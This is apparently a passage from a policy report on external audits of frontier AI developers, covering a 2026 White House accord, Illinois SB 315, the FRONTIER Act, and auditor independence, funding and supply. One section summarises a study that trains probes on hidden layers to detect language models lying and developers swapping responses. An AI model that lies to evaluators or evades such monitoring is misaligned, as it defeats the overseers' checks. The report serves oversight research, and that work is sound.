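In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. For the most capable models, the code asks for tests by independent outside evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers that can't find anyone qualified. The developer chooses the evaluators and reports to the Commission's AI Office, while the public may see only a summary. This testing doesn't amount to a regular audit of the whole company.

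Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that the White House accord of 29 September is also voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to internal controls, internal monitoring, outside audits and board oversight. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reported that federal legislation might follow. Until it does, a company that breaks a "morally binding" promise may be embarrassed, but it faces no fine under the accord.

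The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are also to announce, by 31 December, a process for controls that, among other things, "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". They committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim for an independent board committee to review compliance by that date.

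Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could sign a contract on 31 December and meet the deadline without receiving any findings that year. The auditor might also start a month before the standards exist. This would be harmless if it spent January planning the work, but if it helped write the standards, it would later be judging its own advice.

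Under the accord, one company could hire a team for six months with access to its internal models, another could pay for a two-week review of its paperwork, and both could say they had hired an external auditor. Desai (2026) gives a similar example in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece for Fortune, and argues that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter qualifications could bring it customers and keep out competitors, but the criticism is still fair.

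According to Desai, the accord relies on the internal team to address risks and on the board committee to oversee the response. Unlike an outside auditor, a board can delay a release. But it answers to shareholders who may want the release to go ahead, and the public may not learn what it decided.

### Can data and computing power make up for less access?

Most of these texts treat access as a question of what the auditor may see. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested whether an auditor with less access to a model can compensate with more data or computing power. If so, a developer that refuses to reveal a model's inner workings could offer the auditor more data or computing power instead.

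A neural network passes its input through a series of layers to produce an output. A customer sees only the output, while an auditor with deeper access could also see the numbers in the hidden layers. Goyal and colleagues first gave the auditor only the output, then added the raw scores behind it, and then the hidden layers, one at a time, from the output back towards the input. They also varied how many questions the auditor could ask and the size of the auditor's probe, a small neural network trained to carry out the audit.

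They used three tasks:

| Task | Models audited | Questions allowed | Most useful resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | Data and computing power |
| Detect whether the developer swapped in the response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | Access, especially to the early hidden layers |
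| Detect whether a model's reply is a lie | 4 language models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | Access to the first hidden layer reached from the output |

For each combination of access, data and computing power, the researchers trained probes of several designs and kept the best score. They could draw a curve through the combinations that gave the same score. Suppose 80 questions with output alone gave the same error as 50 questions with access to the hidden layers. An auditor could then accept less access in exchange for 30 more questions. If no number of extra questions produced the same result, the developer would have nothing equivalent to offer.

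The results for the first task make sense because the fairness gap is a fact about outputs. It is the difference between the model's average predictions for the two groups:

gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

If an auditor averaged the answers, going from 4 questions to 100 would make the random error about five times smaller, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions (√(100 ÷ 4) = 5). Looking inside the model helps much less when the auditor can already measure the quantity of interest from outside. This fits with Gender Shades, which measured large gaps using an ordinary customer's access and a well-chosen set of faces.

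In the second task, a dishonest developer is asked how its model responds to one person's application but reports the response to someone else's. Access to the model's internals was decisive here, and the early layers helped most, probably because they retain a lot of information about the input the model actually received. A developer willing to swap an answer might also falsify the internal numbers, so a real auditor would need to confirm where those numbers came from.

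In the third task, the first step into the hidden layers helped most, while data and computing power helped modestly. When Goyal and colleagues tested the probes on kinds of lies missing from the training data, deeper access did not always help, but a larger probe did. This matters for frontier models because an auditor can't collect examples of every lie in advance. A probe with very detailed access may learn features of the lies in its training data that don't apply to new ones.

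These experiments are too limited to give exact exchange rates. The first two tasks used small models, and each model in the fairness task had only five inputs and learned from artificial data. The language models were much larger but still far from the frontier, and the researchers knew which replies were lies, which an auditor looking for deception in a new model usually doesn't know. Goyal and colleagues say their method is for researchers in a controlled setting, and that a better probe might do more with the same resources.

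The study also varied only three resources, and it is most relevant to the part of an audit that tests a model's behaviour. In an audit of a company, the main evidence is often interviews, logs and internal documents. No amount of computing power, for example, would have revealed the problems with Anthropic's employee survey.

SB 315 entitles an auditor to materials, and the FRONTIER Act adds systems and staff, but neither sets a minimum number of queries or amount of computing power. An auditor with full access to a model could still run out of money after a few hundred tests. The Hugging Face investigators depended on free use of OpenAI's model for their analysis. An audit contract should state the query limit and computing budget as well as the level of access.

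### Who should pay the auditor

In Illinois, the developer picks and pays the auditor. SB 315 forbids either side to have a financial interest in the other and prohibits fees that depend on the result. These rules would bar an auditor who owned shares in the company, but they would not stop a company from asking three firms how strictly they would interpret its framework and hiring the most lenient one. The statute also doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether free use of a company's models would count.

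Brundage and colleagues propose several measures to protect auditors' independence from the developers that pay them. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor, and people moving between developers and auditors would have to wait before starting their new jobs. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, since under these rules the developer would still decide whether to renew the auditor's contract.

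Illinois could assign the auditors itself and pay them from a common fund. It already has a way to collect the money, since the law charges each large developer a share of the cost of administering it. The main objection is that a state agency might choose badly, particularly in the first years, when it would have little experience with frontier models. Developers may also share more information with an auditor they know, although the law could require them to cooperate.

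Donors could also fund audits, as they fund METR, but donations might not support yearly audits of every large developer. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to report their funding sources.

### Licences and the shortage of auditors

SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and to have demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts on the safety of frontier models. But no such standards exist for auditing frontier safety, and the law doesn't appoint anyone to decide who is competent. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the profession the law describes does not yet exist.

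Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors at different levels and in different specialities. They also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit US companies. The new body would be a nonprofit with the power to revoke accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. It could catch a firm whose reports were always favourable, a pattern readers can't see from a single report.

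The FRONTIER Act would give this power to the Under Secretary. A verifier would lose its licence if the models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the company failed to make. That gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems in writing. The bill would protect them from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Without that protection, a single disaster could bankrupt a verifier, and insurers might refuse to cover it. But the protection would also leave a careless verifier with little to fear beyond losing its licence.

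Applicants would also have to demonstrate independence from the AI industry. A strict reading of this requirement might exclude some of the people best able to do the work, including METR staff with close ties to people at AI companies, but a lax one would make it almost meaningless. Accounting and security firms may have fewer such ties, but most of their experience is with financial records and ordinary software.

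One solution is to combine the two kinds of expertise. Desai mentions a joint offering from the American accountants' professional body and AIUC, the AI Underwriting Company, that pairs a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Quarterly re-testing would improve on an annual audit. But both organisations stand to gain from the offering, and its existence doesn't show that the tests are hard enough for a frontier developer.

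The number of people needed for these audits may be manageable. METR's autumn assessment of research speed at Anthropic took about 28 weeks of one person's work. At that rate, two assessments a year at each of six companies would take 6 × 2 × 28 = 336 weeks, or about seven full-time people. But METR was answering only one main question. If examining a company's entire framework, safeguards and governance took ten times as much work, the audits would need about 70 people. They would all have to understand frontier models and have no financial interest in the companies that make them. The developers want to hire many of the same people and can probably pay them more.

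The FRONTIER Act takes the shortage of auditors into account. Its larger assessments would become compulsory only a year after the Under Secretary licenses a verifier with room for a client, so they would never start if no qualified verifier applied. The bill also asks the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number of verifiers and how independent they seem. Illinois has instead set a fixed date, so if there are too few good auditors in 2028, a developer there will have to hire a weak one or risk a fine of up to $1 million.
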